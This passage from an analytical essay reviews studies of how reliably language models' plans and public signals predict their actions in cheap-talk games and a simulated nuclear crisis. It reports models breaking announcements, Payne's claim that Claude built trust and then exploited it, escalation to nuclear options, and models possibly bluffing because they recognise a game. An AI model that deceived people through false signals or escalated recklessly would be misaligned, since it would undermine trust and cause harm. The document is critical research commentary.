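These cases also show that a high premeditation rate differs from predictive agreement. GPT-5.2's earnings imply that it ordered the expensive dish in all 1,000 decisions, so anyone who knew that base rate could predict its order without reading the plan or the announcement. Llama's earnings in El Farol Bar likewise imply that it almost never went, even though it kept announcing that it would. The published shares for the two-action games allow a direct comparison of how often the plan and the announcement matched the action.

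| Game | Model | Action matched plan | Action matched announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| El Farol Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
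| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

The plan predicted the action better than the announcement did in eight of the nine rows, but the near-perfect matches come from players who hardly varied their action. In El Farol Bar, the plan matched the action 62% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 68% for Claude. This is at best a modest improvement over always guessing the more common action, which would be right at least half the time.

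Some of the agreement between plans and actions may also come from the model repeating what it reads, because the final prompt shows each player its private plan again just before it acts. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the plan caused the action. Hiding the plan at the final stage would show how much of the agreement remains without the reminder.

### Changing course after hearing the others

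GPT-5.2 did have access to its plan in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but still departed from it almost half the time. Its announcement predicted its action better than the plan did. The players announce in turn, so an announcement, unlike the plan, can take account of what earlier players have said.

Shi and colleagues label a deviation "impulsive" when a player announces its plan honestly and then does something else. The label is a little unfair in this game, because a player who has offered to volunteer and then hears others offer too has a sensible reason to withdraw. If *P* is the chance that at least one other player actually volunteers, withdrawing earns *P* − 5(1 − *P*) = 6*P* − 5 on average, compared with 0 for volunteering. Withdrawing is therefore better on average only if *P* is above 5/6.

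But all the players can reason this way at once, and then nobody volunteers. In the first round, none of the 100 Llama players volunteered, so each lost 5 points, and 98 of them had broken their announcements. Nobody volunteered in any Claude group either, so those players also lost 5 points each. GPT-5.2 did better at first, but the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% at the start to about a third from the fourth round. It averaged −0.73 points over all ten rounds, so its players would have done better by always volunteering.

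In some of the other games, announcements became more accurate with experience, either because the model changed only what it announced or because it also changed what it did. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6% in the second. Its earnings stayed close to 2.00, so it was still ordering the expensive dish but now announced it. Similarly, GPT-5.2 ended up announcing truthfully in Public Goods that it would contribute almost nothing. Claude's earnings in that game rose to 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two tokens, so it changed its contributions as well as its announcements.

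In mixed groups where one Llama player announced before four Claude players, Llama averaged 0.02 in the Diner's Dilemma and the Claude players averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other players' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as cheap talk. This is plausible, but their data don't support it well. In all-Llama groups, every player announced "expensive", yet Llama ordered the cheap dish anyway. In the mixed groups, Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements only 55% of the time, the reverse of what the explanation implies. A general habit of ordering the cheap dish would account for much of Llama's loss.

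### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, compared announcements and actions in a more elaborate setting. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an actual action, which could differ from the signal.

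The signal and the action both came from a list of 30 options, which Payne calls an escalation ladder. The models saw a verbal description of each option but not the number assigned to it. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the starting positions is 0, a full-scale conventional assault is 80, a tactical nuclear strike is 450, a threat against major cities is 850 and strategic nuclear war is 1,000. An action counted as matching a signal if their numbers were within 50 points of each other.

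| Model | Action matched signal | Action higher | Action lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne's text gives an overall match rate of about 70%, but the plain average of these three figures is 65.7%. Weighting them by the approximate number of turns each model played gives GPT-5.2 more weight, but raises the average only to about 67%.

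Payne doesn't compare this with a baseline, but the opponents' forecasts provide one. The opponents had followed the game so far but hadn't seen the current signal, and about 59% of their forecasts came within the same 50 points of the actual move. About 67% of the signals came that close, an improvement of about 8 percentage points out of a possible 41, or about 0.2. So the signals carried some information, but much less than a match rate of 70% suggests.

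The setting is also not quite cheap talk because, according to the detailed description of the turns, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. A false signal therefore couldn't trick the opponent on the turn when the model sent it. It could only affect the model's reputation later, because the opponent received a record of recent signals and actions. Another passage in the appendix doesn't fit this account, as it describes signals as a channel of communication within the turn.

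### Claude's signals at low and high stakes

In Payne's study, Claude followed its signals more reliably at low stakes than at high stakes. For actions below 200 on the ladder, Claude matched its signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, its action was higher than its signal in 70% of cases, and above 500 in 60%. Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude built trust while little was at stake and exploited it later.

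These figures fit Claude's overall match rate of 71.7% only if roughly three-quarters of its moves were at the low level. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects Claude's behavior when the stakes were low, and it is a very poor guide to the nuclear turns.

But the scale exaggerates the contrast. Options at the bottom are close together, so a model that signals a formal protest (3) and then sends troops across the border (50) counts as matching its signal. So does a model that signals a conventional assault (80) and then announces that it is considering nuclear weapons (125). From 350 to 950, neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of even one step counts as a mismatch.

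Payne also grouped the turns by action instead of by signal. An action near the top of the ladder has many possible signals below it and few above, so even random mismatches would make high actions seem to exceed their signals. Sorting the same turns by signal, and counting steps instead of points, would show how often Claude went further than a particular signal, which is what an opponent needs to know. The gap between 3% at the low level and 60 to 70% above it is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but its true size is unclear.

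The evidence that Claude meant to deceive is even weaker. Payne quotes Claude acknowledging that it was escalating "significantly above my predicted opponent action". Claude was comparing its move with its forecast of the opponent's move, not with its own signal. The prompt required this comparison in a "consistency statement", where Claude had to justify acting below the forecast or accept the risk of matching or exceeding it. Claude signalled 175 and chose 850 on that turn, but the quotation doesn't show that this large gap was deliberate.

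An action on this ladder can itself be an announcement. For example, threatening to destroy cities (850) ranks above carrying out a tactical strike (450). When Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened cities instead, it followed one statement with a stronger one. Accounts of the study also blur the distinction between threats and use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes models "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios, while the paper gives the same percentage for games with tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that such weapons were deployed in almost all games.

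### Escalation by choice and by accident

Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation software would raise it by one to three steps. Only the affected player learned that this was an accident.

Three actions reached strategic nuclear war (1,000), but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. The main text states this clearly, but four of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose 1,000. The main text is probably right, because 1,000 is one step above 950 and three above 725, and the accident rule allows increases of those sizes.

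One of Payne's main examples comes from a game about the survival of a regime. GPT-5.2 signalled 350 on turn 18 but acted at only 80. On turn 19, it signalled 725 and chose 725, but the paper lists its action as 1,000. Payne presents this as a model exploiting a reputation for restraint. However, the opponent was surprised partly because it hadn't yet seen the turn 19 signal, and partly because the software made the attack much worse than the one GPT-5.2 chose.

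If Payne calculated the match rates from the final actions, accidents would also count as broken signals in other games. Given the number of nuclear-level actions in the study, there were probably 13 to 40 accidents, or 2 to 6% of all moves. Counting them this way wouldn't change the ranking of the models, but it would inflate the share of actions that exceeded their signals.

The title of a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, is based on the study's three cases of strategic nuclear war, two by accident and one by choice. The author argues that this headline is accurate but misleading, and that other headlines about the study deserve the same suspicion. Three cases are too few to support a claim about how likely nuclear war is, whether by accident or by choice.

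### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, and the share of games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike rose from 17% to 100%. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

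GPT-5.2's behavior in the open-ended games predicted its later moves poorly, and its opponents misjudged them. Before GPT-5.2 attacked in the regime game, Gemini cited its opponent's record of not following through and forecast an all-out conventional effort.

However, the deadline may not be the cause. Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, and some of those scenarios strongly encourage escalation. Both leaders read in the first-strike prompt that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in the regime prompt that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be responding to the scenario as much as to the deadline. To separate the two, a researcher could run the same scenario with and without the deadline. The difference in win rates could also be due to chance, since a split as uneven as none of four against six of eight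 would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference.

### Playing a leader in a game

The models were speaking as leaders whose profiles specified their tolerance for risk. One leader was a cautious intellectual with a moderate tolerance for risk. The other was "unpredictable", had a high tolerance for risk and was prone to dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a tool, it may have been repeating its assigned profile. One of the remarks Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's preference for unpredictability comes, according to its footnote, from Claude, which was playing the same leader.

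Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. This is a reasonable argument that the models differ, since a shared script can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini behaved so differently. But it doesn't show that a model's signals would be equally reliable without the role. Separate match rates for each leader would help, because a model playing the unpredictable leader has almost been told to break its word.

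A model could also recognise that it is in a game or a test. "State Alpha" and "State Beta" are clearly fictional, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. A model that does so might treat a nuclear threat as a way to win points, and bluff more freely than it would if the consequences were real. The same applies to Shi and colleagues' games, whose prompts told the models that the goal was to maximise their payout.

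An article in War on the Rocks, a national security commentary outlet, argues that it is a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study how people think. The article accepts that such games can reveal how the models themselves behave, which is the relevant use for predicting a model's actions from its signals.

The escalation itself may not generalise far. Payne cites two studies from 2024 that also found models prone to escalate, one of which compared them with national security experts. But League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, at first got a different result when they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. Over several turns, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson were surprised, having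 expected escalation from the earlier work, and then raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. If a change of scenario can make a restrained player aggressive, how often its signals were true in one crisis may be a poor guide to how often they will be true in the next.
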